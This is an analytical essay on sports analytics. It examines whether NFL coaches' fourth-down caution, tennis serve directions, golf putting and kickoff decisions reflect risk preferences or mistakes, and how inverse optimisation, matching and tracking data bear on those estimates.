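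Several explanations that would justify the teams' caution fail. Simulated final scores showed that seven early points raise the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three do, slightly more than in proportion, so a team trying to win had no reason to give up expected points by choosing a likely three over a risky seven. Teams were also cautious when they were behind and should have welcomed risk, kicking about half of the 1,147 times that the first-quarter analysis favoured going for it. A very bad play did not seem to hurt a team's later performance, as it would if a failed attempt destroyed momentum.

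A more serious objection is that coaches may have private information, such as knowledge of an injury or the exact distance to go. However, on the 512 fourth downs in their own half where the averages favoured going for it, teams did so only 7 times. For private information to explain this, coaches would have to know that their chances were far below average almost every time and far above average the few other times. The attempts they made should then have gone unusually well, and they did not. The hidden yardage that Lopez found in the official records does affect the estimates for fourth-and-1, but it could hardly reverse the case for going for it at the 2-yard line, where the estimated chance of success is more than twice what the team needs.

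### Caution or miscalculation

One of Romer's two broad explanations is that coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during a game more than they enjoy seeing it rise. On fourth-and-1 between the opponents' 35- and 40-yard lines, teams punted or kicked about half the time. A punt leaves the team with a 51 percent chance of winning. Going for it leads to 57 percent with probability 0.64 and to 47 percent with probability 0.36. Compared with the punt, the average gain is 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 percentage points and the average loss is 0.36 × 4 = 1.44. A coach who is indifferent between the two choices must give losses almost three times as much weight as gains.

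The other explanation is that coaches want to win but rely on intuition. Failed attempts may stick in their memories and lead them to underestimate the chance of success. These two explanations match the coach who fears blame and the coach who misjudges his chances in the earlier example, and they can't be told apart from the fourth-down record alone.

Romer proposed that coaches' behaviour over time would show whether they were cautious because of their preferences or because they were making mistakes. Experience, better data and formal analysis would gradually lead them to go for it more often if they were making mistakes, but their behaviour would stay the same if it reflected their preferences.

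### What the later increase shows

Coaches were slow to change. A 2006 ESPN article used the paper as its main example of football's resistance to new ideas, noting that it had been online for more than four years. *What was lost?*, a later study of fourth downs, reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions because of the paper.

By 2019, teams were clearly going for it more often. According to NFL's *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020), they did so on 26.2 percent of fourth downs with five or fewer yards to gain, excluding high-leverage situations, the highest rate in at least two decades. Brill, Yurko and Wyner found a rate of 49 percent for clear cases from 2018 to 2022, compared with 10 percent in Romer's first-quarter data, although the two samples differ in the stage of the game and in how clear the case had to be.

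By Romer's own test, the increase is evidence that coaches had been making mistakes. But the test assumes that a coach with fixed preferences will keep making the same choices, which is true only if his circumstances stay the same. A coach who dreads criticism will kick while critics attack failed gambles and go for it once they start to attack timid kicks, even if his preferences and his beliefs about the odds don't change. The complaints about cowardly kicking after Payton's gamble in January 2026 suggest that coaches now face more criticism for caution.

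The game may also have changed. If offenses now gain short yardage more easily, a coach who always chose correctly would go for it more often than his predecessors did. An analyst could check this by recalculating the optimum for each season and testing whether coaches' choices have moved closer to it, not just whether attempts have increased. Changed play can't explain all of the earlier gap, because Romer compared coaches' choices from 1998 to 2000 with the success rates of those same seasons.

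Differences between coaches suggest that something besides information influences their choices. In the league's figures, Doug Pederson of Philadelphia was the most willing to go for it and Bruce Arians of Tampa Bay was among the least, though both could read the same public research. Seven of the 11 most aggressive coaches reached the playoffs in 2019, but this is weak evidence that going for it wins games, because a coach with a good offense has more reason to do so.

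### Why tennis servers have to mix

On fourth down, an analyst can usually name one best choice, but a tennis server has no single best direction, because a receiver who knows where the ball is going will return it better. Game theory makes the testable prediction that the server will mix directions unpredictably.

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) illustrates the idea with a simple game. The server chooses left or right, the receiver leans one way in anticipation, and the table gives the server's chance of winning the point.

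| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve to the right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent of points whichever way he serves. If the receiver leans left half the time, serves to the left win 68.5 percent and serves to the right win 61 percent, so the server should serve left until the receiver adjusts. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing his mixture. In a game like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy is also the minimax strategy, which minimizes the damage the best possible opponent could do.

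It follows that the server should win equally often in each direction and that his choices should show no pattern over time that a receiver could exploit. An analyst can test both predictions without knowing the numbers in the table or seeing which way the receiver leaned.

Walker and Wooders applied these tests to ten important matches between top male players. They separated the points by server and by the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 groups. Win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. The players fit the prediction of randomness less well, because they switched direction too often. People who try to produce random sequences in experiments make the same mistake.

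With 40 small sets of points, the test could miss moderate errors. If every receiver in the example had leaned left half the time, the test would have had only a 0.58 probability of detecting it. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking records of almost half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Even with this much more data, the men's results fitted the theory closely. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, for instance, men won 65.0 percent of points when they served left and 64.7 percent when they served right.

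Women's win rates fitted the prediction less well. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, the prediction held for receivers in the top half and failed clearly for the rest. The receiver's ranking matters because the receiver's behaviour makes the server's win rates equal. If the rates are unequal, the receiver has left an opening that a server who keeps mixing has failed to use. Both men and women also showed patterns in their serve directions, though these were weaker among higher-ranked men.

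### A contrary result from the whole service game

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached the opposite conclusion about many players of the same kind, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They studied the service game, in which one player serves until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. They also added a third serve direction, straight at the receiver's body, and allowed results to depend on the directions of the server's last two first serves, an influence they call muscle memory.

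For each pair of players, they estimated the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally. They then used dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the game, to find which direction in each situation gives the server the best chance of winning the game. If both players were in equilibrium and the server mixed all three directions, no serving strategy would win more games than any other. Serving left every time would win just as many, as long as the receiver did not notice.

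A small advantage on each point becomes a larger one over a whole game. If a server's share of points won rises from 50 to 55 percent, the share of games won rises from 50 to 62.3 percent. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 percent.

### How both results can fit the same play

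Averages can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose a server wins 70 percent of points when he repeats his previous direction and 60 percent when he changes it. If half his serves to each side repeat the previous direction, he wins 65 percent of points on both sides. Comparing left with right would show no difference, but he could win more points by repeating his previous direction until the receiver noticed.

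This is close to what happened in the data. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning a point for nine of ten elite pairings when they took previous serves into account, but for only two when they ignored previous serves. The older studies may therefore be right that the averages are equal, and the newer one right that servers miss chances in particular situations.

However, the evidence for those missed chances is weaker than it looks. For eight of the ten pairings, the researchers could show statistically that previous directions affected where the server aimed next, but not that they affected the results of serves. The strongest evidence against equilibrium therefore depends on differences in results that are hard to distinguish from noise.

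The predicted gains may also partly reflect luck. Anderson and colleagues typically had 100 to 200 service games for each pairing, and their model had 44 parameters. A program that picks the direction with the highest estimated value will often pick one that did well in the sample by chance. To allow for this, they tested each strategy against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and the gains persisted. But the variations were centred on the same estimates that had produced the strategy, so any luck in those estimates remained. Testing the strategies on later matches would be more convincing. The researchers say that field experiments would be the ultimate test, and that receivers might soon adapt.

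Selection bias is also possible, because the data leave out the speed and spin of the serve and the receiver's position. A server who aims wide only when the receiver is standing too close to the middle will have a misleadingly high win rate on wide serves. Anderson and colleagues answer a similar objection about private information by pointing out that their strategies win more on average even though they use less information than the players have. That answer works only if the recorded win rates would hold when the server chose directions without looking at the receiver.

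They attribute the gap mainly to wrong beliefs. In most cases, the servers' choices were close to the best response given mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. But if a player avoided a certain serve because it hurt his shoulder, a model in which servers care only about winning could explain his choice only by treating him as too pessimistic about that serve.

### Second serves and let serves

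A tennis player who misses his first serve gets a second, but he loses the point if he misses both, so he should take more risk on the first. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of whether professionals balance these risks correctly. Klaassen and Magnus (2009) found that players at Wimbledon took more risk on first serves but would have won more points with riskier second serves. According to Anderson and colleagues, the estimated losses were not large.

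Ely, Gauriot and Page (2017) used a chance event in tennis, the let, as a natural experiment. A let is called when a serve touches the net and still lands in the correct area, and the server then repeats the serve. Players divided risk between their first and second serves in a way that was generally consistent with the optimum.

Ordinary comparisons of first and second serves have a selection problem, because a second serve happens only after a miss. Second serves may therefore be more common when the server is tired or the wind is strong. A let depends largely on chance contact with the net, so a comparison that uses lets is less likely to confuse such conditions with the effect of the player's strategy. That comparison still cannot show what the player was trying to achieve, and a player who balances risk well between two serves may still choose the direction of each serve badly.

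### Effort and reference points

Professionals also decide when to try hardest. Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026) note in *Rules create unequal rewards* that points won in a lost tennis game count for nothing, so a player who is far behind may do better to save energy for the next game. They analysed 226,795 games by 178 players. Two of the women each won 39 percent of points when receiving, but one won 30 percent of her receiving games and the other 22 percent, because they won their points at different scores.

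For each player, Yoshizawa and colleagues calculated the best available trade-off between winning games and playing fewer points, keeping the player's average success rate fixed. Players who won more matches came closer to this optimum. The optimum often involved winning fewer points after falling far behind, which the researchers interpret as saving effort. Opponent strength could also explain some of this pattern, because a player falls behind 0–3 more often against strong opponents and would win fewer points at that score even if she tried equally hard on every point.

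Loss aversion is the tendency to care more about falling short of a reference point than about beating it by the same amount. Golf provides an unusually clear test of it. A player's tournament result depends on total strokes, but every hole also has a par, the number of strokes an expert should need. Making a putt for birdie, which is one stroke under par, improves the player's total by exactly as much as making a putt for par.

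In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts by professional golfers. The golfers made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than similar par putts. The comparison accounts for the player and the distance, so differences in skill or putt length do not explain the result. Inexperience and low stakes don't explain it either.

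The official objective gives golfers no reason to treat par putts and birdie putts differently, so they seem to be responding to par itself. This response could be a preference or a mistake. A golfer may hate finishing a hole over par and accept a slightly worse total to avoid it. Or he may want the lowest total and fail to notice that he concentrates less on birdie putts. An inferred reward function with a penalty for finishing over par would predict both golfers' putts, but only the first golfer would endorse that penalty on reflection.

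### A gap in the player or in the model

Every such test compares a choice with an optimum the analyst has calculated, so an error in the calculation can look like an error by the player. This happens more easily when the options are close in value. On fourth-and-1 between the opponents' 35- and 40-yard lines, Romer estimated a 64 percent chance of success, and going for it was the better choice at anything above 39 percent. The model would have to be wrong by 25 percentage points for a typical kick to be the better choice. When kicking and going for it are almost equally good, an error of one or two points would be enough to change which is better.

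Agreement with the optimum can also mislead. The equal win rates in tennis might mean that servers choose well in every situation, or that their mistakes cancel out in the average. An analyst who took the averages as proof of good play would interpret each mistake as what the server wanted.

Even when no plausible modelling error could explain a large gap between a player's choices and the computed optimum, the gap shows only that the player did not maximise the objective the analyst chose. The coaches who kicked all nine times from the 2-yard line were almost certainly not maximising their chance of winning. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may have known them and preferred three safe points to being questioned about a failed gamble.

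## Inferring American football coaches' attitude to risk

Sandholtz and colleagues use inverse optimisation to infer what attitude to risk would make NFL coaches' fourth-down decisions optimal. They keep the official points as the reward and estimate only how a coach weighs the different numbers of points he might end up with. Most IRL models instead assume a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average reward, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. Under that assumption, a coach's caution can distort the rewards an analyst infers.

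### A quantile in place of an average

The model rests on what Sandholtz and colleagues call the next-state value. This is the points from the fourth-down play itself plus the net points the team can expect over the rest of the game from the situation that follows, if both teams then play like the league average. The coach can't know which situation will follow, so each choice gives a range of possible values, each with its own probability. A risk-neutral coach picks the action with the highest average. The coach in the model picks the action a that maximises

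q_τ(s, a) = the τ-quantile of V(s, a)

where V(s, a) is the next-state value of action a in state s, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. A low τ describes a cautious coach, like the one in the earlier punting example who maximised the 0.40 quantile. On fourth-and-4, 38 yards from the opponents' goal line, a coach with a low τ punts, one with a higher τ tries a field goal, and one with a still higher τ goes for it.

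When an attempt can only succeed or fail, and the value of a kick lies between the values of those two results, the coach goes for it if the chance of success is greater than 1 − τ. With τ = 0.4, he needs better than a 60 percent chance, however valuable success would be.

The quantile applies only to the next play, and the model averages everything after it. Sandholtz and colleagues could have used a quantile of all the points in the rest of the game, but that would assume the coach applies the same τ to every later decision. They considered this implausible because coaches seem to treat fourth downs differently from other situations. They also acknowledge that no coach's real objective is exactly a quantile, since he may care about winning, doing what other coaches do, and much else.

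### Fitting τ to nine seasons

The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each choice from 2014 to 2022. In situations where coaches almost never go for it, the counts were too small to trust, and in the first results going for it came out as the best choice in isolated, implausible spots. They therefore added third-down plays, as Romer had, and smoothed the estimates so that a choice never becomes more valuable as the team gets farther from the goal line or the first down.

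They then searched for the τ with the lowest mismatch loss, which is the share of recorded decisions that differ from what a coach with that τ would have done. In a made-up example, a coach faces three kinds of fourth down, ten times each, with success chances of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. He goes for it eight times on the first kind, three times on the second and once on the third.

| τ | What a coach with this τ would do | Mismatches out of 30 |
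|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | Always kick | 12 |
| Above 0.35, up to 0.45 | Go for it only at 0.65 | 6 |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.55 | Go for it at 0.65 and 0.55 | 10 |
| Above 0.55 | Always go for it | 18 |

Every τ in the second row fits equally well. When values tie, Sandholtz and colleagues report their median, which here is 0.40. The estimate can also stay the same when the coach's behaviour changes. If the coach went for it four times instead of three at 0.55, the mismatches in the second row would rise to 7, but the same values of τ would still fit best.

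The researchers measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling whole games 200 times. For each sample, they re-estimated the probabilities and values and found the best-fitting set of τ values. The spread across samples therefore reflects both the ties and the limited number of games.

### How weakly the choices determine τ

In each half of the field, a coach faces about fifty recorded kinds of fourth down and usually has only two realistic options, so many values of τ give identical decisions. The problem is worst at the extremes, because a coach who always punts cannot show any more caution. Two such coaches could have very different attitudes to risk, and observing more punts would not distinguish them. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore restrict their estimates to values from 0.2 to 0.8, and note that for a coach near either limit the true uncertainty extends to 0 or 1.

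They also wanted to let a coach's attitude vary with the situation, but the data allow very little of this. With three actions, an analyst can group situations by whether coaches mostly punt, try field goals or go for it, and give each group a τ that always recommends its most common action. No finer division can fit better, so three attitudes to risk achieve the same loss as 99, one for every recorded kind of fourth down.

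The researchers chose two values, one for each half of the field. They compared 344 ways of dividing the situations in two. A boundary at the 40-yard line fitted best, but midfield was almost as good and easier to interpret. With the midfield boundary, the model matches about 85 percent of decisions, but a rule of always kicking would also match most of them, because coaches kick on most fourth downs.

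### What the estimates show

Overall, coaches behaved as if they were maximising low quantiles, but they accepted more risk in the opponents' half than in their own. Sandholtz and colleagues divided the decisions into 20 bands by the team's estimated chance of winning, and in 19 of them τ was higher in the opponents' half. The difference was large when a team was unlikely to win and shrank as its chances improved.

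When their chance of winning was below 20 percent, coaches took far more risk in the fourth quarter than earlier in the game. Above 20 percent, the quarter made almost no difference. Coaches may know how to gamble but do so only when defeat is close and a failed attempt will bring little blame. But the right decision is also easier to see when a team is behind and has no time for another possession, so coaches could have taken more risk because the calculation was simpler.

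Coaches' estimated tolerance of risk rose over the nine seasons in both halves of the field, and rose more in the opponents' half. But the model has no separate term for beliefs, so the estimated τ would also rise if coaches had simply learned that attempts succeed more often than they had thought. Sandholtz said in *Risk it or kick it?*, an article from his university, BYU, that coaches are generally "trending towards the optimal behavior" in statistical models. By Romer's test, that trend fits coaches correcting mistakes at least as well as it fits a growing taste for risk.

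The same article ranks Nick Sirianni of Philadelphia as the sixth most willing of 85 coaches to take risks and puts Andy Reid of Kansas City in the middle. The exact ranks are not very reliable, because a coach needed only 25 decisions in each half of the field, within a given range of winning chances, to be included. Estimates varied widely between coaches in the opponents' half but hardly at all in their own. The similarity in their own half may be partly an artefact, because the data cannot separate the values of τ for coaches who almost always punt.

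Sandholtz and colleagues also asked whether bolder coaches gained more points. They calculated the average points gained on fourth down for each combination of coach, season, range of winning chances and half of the field, leaving out averages based on fewer than 25 decisions. Across 622 observations, the coefficient on τ was 0.769, with a standard error of 0.138, after adjusting for the half of the field and the team's overall strength. An increase of 0.1 in τ went with about 0.08 more points per fourth down. The partial R² was 0.048, so τ accounted for about 5 percent of the variation the other factors left unexplained.

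The association is clear, but it is a weak guide to what would happen if a cautious coach became bolder. A coach with a strong short-yardage offense has good reason to go for it and will gain more when he does, and a rating of the whole team only partly adjusts for that. The size of the association also depends on the details of the analysis. In the first version of the paper, which covered the same seasons, Sandholtz and colleagues reported a coefficient of 0.476 from 508 observations. *What was lost?* is better evidence that caution loses games, because it tried to estimate the causal effect directly. It estimated that the average team loses about 0.4 wins a year through caution.

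### A decision maker with a known objective

Sandholtz and colleagues also fitted τ to the recommendations of the "4th Down Bot", Ben Baldwin's public computer model, as if a coach had made them. The bot always recommends the choice with the best estimated chance of winning, so they expected the same τ in both halves of the field. But the fitted τ implied more tolerance of risk in the opponents' half, as it did for the coaches, although the gap was smaller in some ranges.

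They suggest two causes. The first is selection bias in the play data, which Daly-Grafstein had detected in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*. Teams with a better chance of success are more likely to go for it, and better teams also face more of their fourth downs in the opponents' half. The second is the structure of the bot's win-probability model, which combines many decision trees and allows complicated interactions between its inputs.

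A third likely cause is that the same objective can correspond to different quantiles in different situations. A risk-neutral coach goes for it whenever the chance of success is above some break-even point b. A quantile coach goes for it when the chance is above 1 − τ, so the two always agree only if τ = 1 − b. But b depends on the stakes. Romer's break-even point was 19 percent at the opponents' 2-yard line and 39 percent for fourth-and-1 near their 35-yard line. An analyst would therefore assign the same risk-neutral coach a τ of 0.81 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. Failure does less harm near the opponents' goal line, so this effect would make both the bot and the coaches look bolder there. Real kicks have uncertain results, so the simple formula can't show how much of the gap this effect explains.

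The coaches' estimates are therefore poor evidence that coaches feel differently about risk on the two sides of midfield. In the first version of the paper, Sandholtz and colleagues suggested that loss aversion might explain the gap, because a fourth down in a team's own half has a negative expected value. But a program's recommendations produced a similar gap, and a program has no aversion to losses, so at least part of the coaches' gap may not need a psychological explanation.

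Comparing coaches with the bot in the same half of the field and with the same chance of winning avoids some of this difficulty. Coaches were still more cautious than the bot in almost all of these situations, most of all in their own half when they were likely to lose. The main exception was in the opponents' half when the chance of winning was below 5 percent, when coaches took about as much risk as the bot.

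But the bot is an imperfect standard. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the data may make it too aggressive, which would exaggerate the coaches' caution. They also kept its win-probability estimates fixed across the bootstrap samples, so the estimate of τ looks more certain than it is. When Brill and colleagues refitted their own model to each sample, they were confident in most recommendations only where the better choice raised the chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points. The coaches who most often followed the clear recommendations included John Harbaugh, whose organization favours analytics, but also Ron Rivera and Pat Shurmur, who have more traditional reputations. Coaches who go for it when the case is obvious can still be cautious in general.

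Even a well-measured difference between coaches and the bot would not show what caused it. Sandholtz told BYU that coaches think about their reputation and how owners, managers and fans see them, and that the model accounts for this "through coach-specific risk parameters". This means τ combines all these influences. Two coaches could have the same τ, one because he hates bad results and the other because he fears his team's owner. The paper's conclusion that the method can show why coaches decide as they do is therefore too strong.

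Estimates of τ also reflect coaches' beliefs. Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, found that NFL coaches respond to the outcomes of earlier fourth downs in the same game, and more strongly to failures than to successes. They connect this to the weight coaches give to recent events and to a belief in momentum. A coach who kicks because an earlier attempt failed may have become more pessimistic about his chances without becoming more averse to risk.

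### Kickoffs and loss aversion

Urschel and Zhuang (2011), in *Are NFL Coaches Risk and Loss Averse?*, had already estimated coaches' attitudes from a different decision, how to kick off. Instead of the usual long kick, a team can try an onside kick, a short kick that it hopes to recover itself. According to Hough (2011), in *What NFL Coaches and Investors Have In Common*, Urschel watched all 267 games of the 2009 season and took notes on 2,592 kickoffs. On the possession that followed, the receiving team averaged 1.39 points after a regular kick and 0.88 after a surprise onside kick. Surprise onside kicks seemed to reduce the receiving team's scoring by about half a point, yet onside kicks of all kinds made up only 2 percent of kickoffs.

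Urschel and Zhuang explained this with prospect theory, which measures results as gains and losses from a reference point, here zero points. They estimated a risk coefficient of 0.66 and a loss coefficient of 1.55. In the usual form of the theory, a gain of x points has a subjective value of x^0.66, and a loss of x points feels 1.55 times as bad as the gain feels good. Gaining seven points therefore feels only 1.75 times as good as gaining three. This model changes how much each result counts, whereas the quantile model changes which part of the range of results the coach considers.

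The evidence that coaches gave up points by avoiding surprise onside kicks is weak, and they might have been right to avoid them. These kicks were so rare that the difference of half a point had a p-value of 0.68, which means a gap at least this large would be common even if the two kinds of kick were equally good. Surprise onside kicks also worked partly because nobody expected them, and using them more often would have made them less effective.

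Teams showed little sign of caution in the other kickoff decision. A receiving team that catches the ball in its own end zone, the area behind its goal line, can start from its 20-yard line or run the ball out. Runs reached beyond the 26-yard line on average, but teams lost the ball on 2 percent of them. Teams ran about 60 percent of the time. Hough argues that they should have run even more, but acknowledges that players sometimes make this decision without consulting the coach. Players may also run mainly when they have room, so the average run may overstate what they would gain by running on the other kicks.

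Zhuang suspected that coaches depart from the best play partly because of their attitude to risk and partly because they optimise imperfectly. Sandholtz and colleagues assume that coaches optimise perfectly given their attitude to risk. This makes that attitude easier to estimate, but any mistakes coaches make are then attributed to it.

### Do strong hockey teams seek risk?

In *Risk, Reward, and Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey Analytics*, Xu, Schulte and colleagues reached a different conclusion about hockey, that strong teams take many risks. Using 1,196 National Hockey League games from 2018–19, they estimated a distribution of future scoring chances after each action. They measured an action's risk by how much it changed the standard deviation of this distribution, then added up the changes over the season. Teams' totals had a correlation of 0.90 with their league points.

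This measure probably reflects a team's strength more than its appetite for risk. If a team's chance of scoring is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. An action that raises the chance from 30 to 40 percent therefore raises the variance from 0.21 to 0.24. A team that often improves a modest chance of scoring will look risk-seeking, even if it never had a safer alternative. Strong teams may also have the puck more, which would give them more actions to count towards the total.

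Other measures of risk gave much weaker results. Xu and colleagues also tracked the 80th percentile of the scoring chance to represent a risk-seeking view and the 20th to represent a risk-averse one. The correlations with league points were 0.51 for the 80th percentile and −0.24 for the 20th. If strong teams simply liked risk, the result should not depend so heavily on how the analyst measures risk.

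Xu and colleagues recognise a similar problem with individual players. A good player may deliberately take a risk by carrying the puck past defenders, while a weaker player may raise the variance by losing it during a promising attack. An error that lowers the chance of scoring from 70 to 60 percent raises the variance from 0.21 to 0.24, as much as the improvement from 30 to 40 percent did.

The paper's introduction contains a better test of risk appetite than the hockey totals, which don't compare options with the same average payoff but different risks. A basketball player who makes 20 percent of his three-point shots and 30 percent of his two-point shots averages 0.6 points per shot from either distance, but he misses three-pointers more often. If he could freely take either shot and consistently chose the two-pointer, that would be evidence of caution.

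### Job security

A coach's caution may come from his job situation rather than his own attitude to risk. There is evidence that job security matters, but the main studies disagree about the direction. In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach (2018) used past careers to predict, before each season, whether a college coach would be dismissed or promoted. Coaches in more danger of dismissal went for it on fourth down less often, and those with better prospects of promotion did so more often. In *Job Security and Risk‐Taking*, Slade and Tolhurst (2019) found that professional coaches with greater job security took less risk.

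In Slade and Tolhurst's model, more job security can make coaches either more or less cautious. Coaches with moderate security become more cautious as their position improves, while those with very low or very high security act more like risk-neutral decision makers. This makes sense if coaches who expect dismissal have little left to lose and those whose jobs are safe have little to fear. But the college result fits this model only if most college coaches were secure enough that further security made them bolder, which seems unlikely for those in danger of dismissal.

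Weak teams could also explain the college result, since a coach in danger of being fired often has a poor offense, which is a good reason to kick. Owens and Roach accounted for other relevant data, but a coach may know things about his players that aren't in the data.

Concern for reputation could also make a losing coach cautious. According to Vanderbilt University (2011), Ranga Ramanujam, David Lehman and other researchers studied 22,603 fourth-down decisions over five NFL seasons and found that teams close to winning were more likely to take risks. A team far behind usually needs the risk more, so this pattern would better suit a coach who wants to avoid a humiliating defeat than one who cares only about winning. Later data from Sandholtz and colleagues partly fit this pattern. The gap between coaches and the bot was widest in a team's own half when it was likely to lose, but losing coaches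 became much bolder in the fourth quarter.

A more direct test would be to compare the same coach's choices before and after a contract extension, with a team of similar strength. If he kicked because he feared dismissal, he should take more risks after the extension, and his τ would rise even though his own attitude to risk had not changed. His choices should stay the same if he kicked because he dislikes bad results for their own sake.

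## When the missing context was later measured

To judge how cautious a coach is, an analyst has to estimate how often going for it would have succeeded on the fourth downs when the coach chose to kick. Early estimates left out the exact distance to the first down, which researchers could later measure with the NFL's tracking data.

### Matching similar fourth downs

In *What was lost?*, Yam and Lopez (2019) estimated how many wins NFL teams gave up by being too cautious on fourth down from 2004 to 2016. They could not simply compare teams that went for it with teams that kicked, because the teams that went for it were usually losing. Losing teams tend to be weaker, so their success rate could understate how well the kicking teams would have done if they had gone for it.

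Yam and Lopez began with 13,172 plays on which a model published by The New York Times recommended going for it. Teams kicked on 71 percent of them. For each play, the researchers estimated a propensity score, which is the probability that a team would go for it given recorded facts such as field position, score, time, weather, betting odds and ratings of both teams. They then paired kicks with attempts that had the same recorded yards to go and a similar propensity score, chance of winning before the play and time on the clock. This produced 7,698 pairs.

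In one pair, Atlanta punted on fourth-and-2 early in a tied game in 2013, and its chance of winning fell by 2.4 percentage points. New England had gone for it from almost the same position in a tied game in 2005, and its chance rose by 8.5 points. The estimated gain that Atlanta missed is the difference, 10.9 points. A single pair is weak evidence, since New England's attempt happened to succeed, but over all the pairs going for it was better by an average of 1.9 points. This added up to 4.7 wins per team over 13 seasons, or about 0.4 a year. The total depends on the win probability model, and the two that Yam and Lopez averaged gave 3.6 and 5.9 wins.

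The estimate measures how much teams lose by being cautious only if nothing important is missing from the data. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, and Yam and Lopez noted that it cannot be tested. The two groups of plays differed substantially on seven recorded variables before matching and on none afterward, but they could still differ on variables that were not recorded.

### The exact distance

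Lopez then checked his earlier work against tracking data from the 2017 to 2019 seasons. For each fourth down, he measured the distance from the ball to the line the team had to reach. On fourth-and-1, the distance was 0.70 yards for attempts and 0.98 for kicks. On fourth-and-2, the distances were nearly the same, at 1.98 yards for attempts and 2.06 for kicks.

The exact distance mattered a great deal within fourth-and-1. Teams with inches to go went for it about 70 percent of the time and succeeded on roughly 79 percent of attempts. Teams with almost two yards to go went for it about 30 percent of the time and succeeded on around 55 percent. The teams that kicked therefore had a worse chance of converting than the teams Yam and Lopez paired them with.

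Lopez repeated the earlier analysis on the new seasons, first with the rounded distance and then with the exact one.

| Estimated benefit of going for it | Rounded distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins per team per season | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Extra win probability per play, in percentage points | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 95 percent interval for the gain per play | 2.6 to 4.9 | 0.6 to 3.4 |

About 40 percent of the benefit disappeared. Both estimates come from the same seasons and share much of their random error, so the overlap between their intervals is not a good reason to doubt the reduction. Lopez gave no interval for the reduction itself, so its exact size is uncertain.

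### Why matching made the hidden difference larger

Lopez found that pairing plays with similar recorded facts generally made their hidden distances to a first down less similar. Over all fourth-and-1 plays, teams that went for it were 0.28 yards closer to a first down than teams that kicked. Among plays with the same probability of an attempt, given the recorded facts, the difference was nearly always larger. Where the recorded facts made an attempt unlikely, teams that tried one were more than half a yard closer.

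If two coaches face the same recorded situation and only one goes for it, something unrecorded must explain the difference. In an invented example of 400 plays, half the teams are trailing late in the game and half are not. In each group, half have 0.5 yards to go and half have 1.5, but the event log lists every play as fourth-and-1.

| Situation | Go for it | Kick |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing late, 0.5 yards to go | 90 | 10 |
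| Trailing late, 1.5 yards to go | 50 | 50 |
| Not trailing late, 0.5 yards to go | 50 | 50 |
| Not trailing late, 1.5 yards to go | 10 | 90 |

Over all 400 plays, the average distance is 0.80 yards for attempts and 1.20 for kicks, a difference of 0.40. The averages are 0.86 and 1.33 for teams trailing late and 0.67 and 1.14 for the rest, a difference of 0.48 yards in each group. In the full set, many coaches went for it from 1.5 yards because they were desperate, which brought the average distance of attempts closer to that of kicks. Matching on score and time removes those cases from the comparison and leaves distance as the main reason for the different choices.

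Suppose attempts succeed 80 percent of the time from 0.5 yards and 55 percent from 1.5 yards. An analyst who uses all the attempts to predict how the kicking teams would have done will overstate their success rate by 10 percentage points. After matching, the error is 12 points.

Matching can still be worthwhile. In the example, trailing has no effect on success, so adjusting for it could not help. In real games, trailing teams are often weaker. Matching corrects for that but makes the error from distance worse, so it could increase or decrease the total error.

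Lopez called this pattern "squeezing the balloon," after an earlier statistical paper on the problem. *Propensity score methods and unobserved covariate imbalance*, a 2014 reply to that paper, objected that its general conclusion followed from its assumptions about how people come to receive a treatment. The objection matters for studies that never measure the hidden variable, because matching may reduce the difference in that variable if, for example, it is closely related to the recorded ones. On fourth-and-1, Lopez could measure the hidden variable and see that the difference had grown.

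### How much caution was left

Coaches were partly right, because they could see when the yard they needed was a long one and kicked more often when it was. Earlier analysts counted some of those sensible kicks as mistakes. But a gain of 0.22 wins a year remained, roughly one win every four or five seasons, and its interval excluded zero. Baumer and colleagues also read the result as evidence that coaches are too conservative, but less so than analysts had thought.

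The exact distance also can't justify every kick. Romer's break-even point for fourth-and-1 near the opponents' 35-yard line was a 39 percent chance of success. Even the longest fourth-and-1 attempts in Lopez's data succeeded about 55 percent of the time. Coaches chose when to make those attempts, so the teams that kicked might have succeeded less often, but their success rate would have to be about 16 percentage points lower for kicking to be the better choice.

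Tracking data have since become common in research. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics*, a 2026 survey of two journals, found that about half of the papers on tactics in the *Journal of Quantitative Analysis in Sports* from 2020 to 2024 used them. One soccer study in the survey used the positions of all 22 players to match game situations and estimate whether crossing the ball creates chances to shoot.

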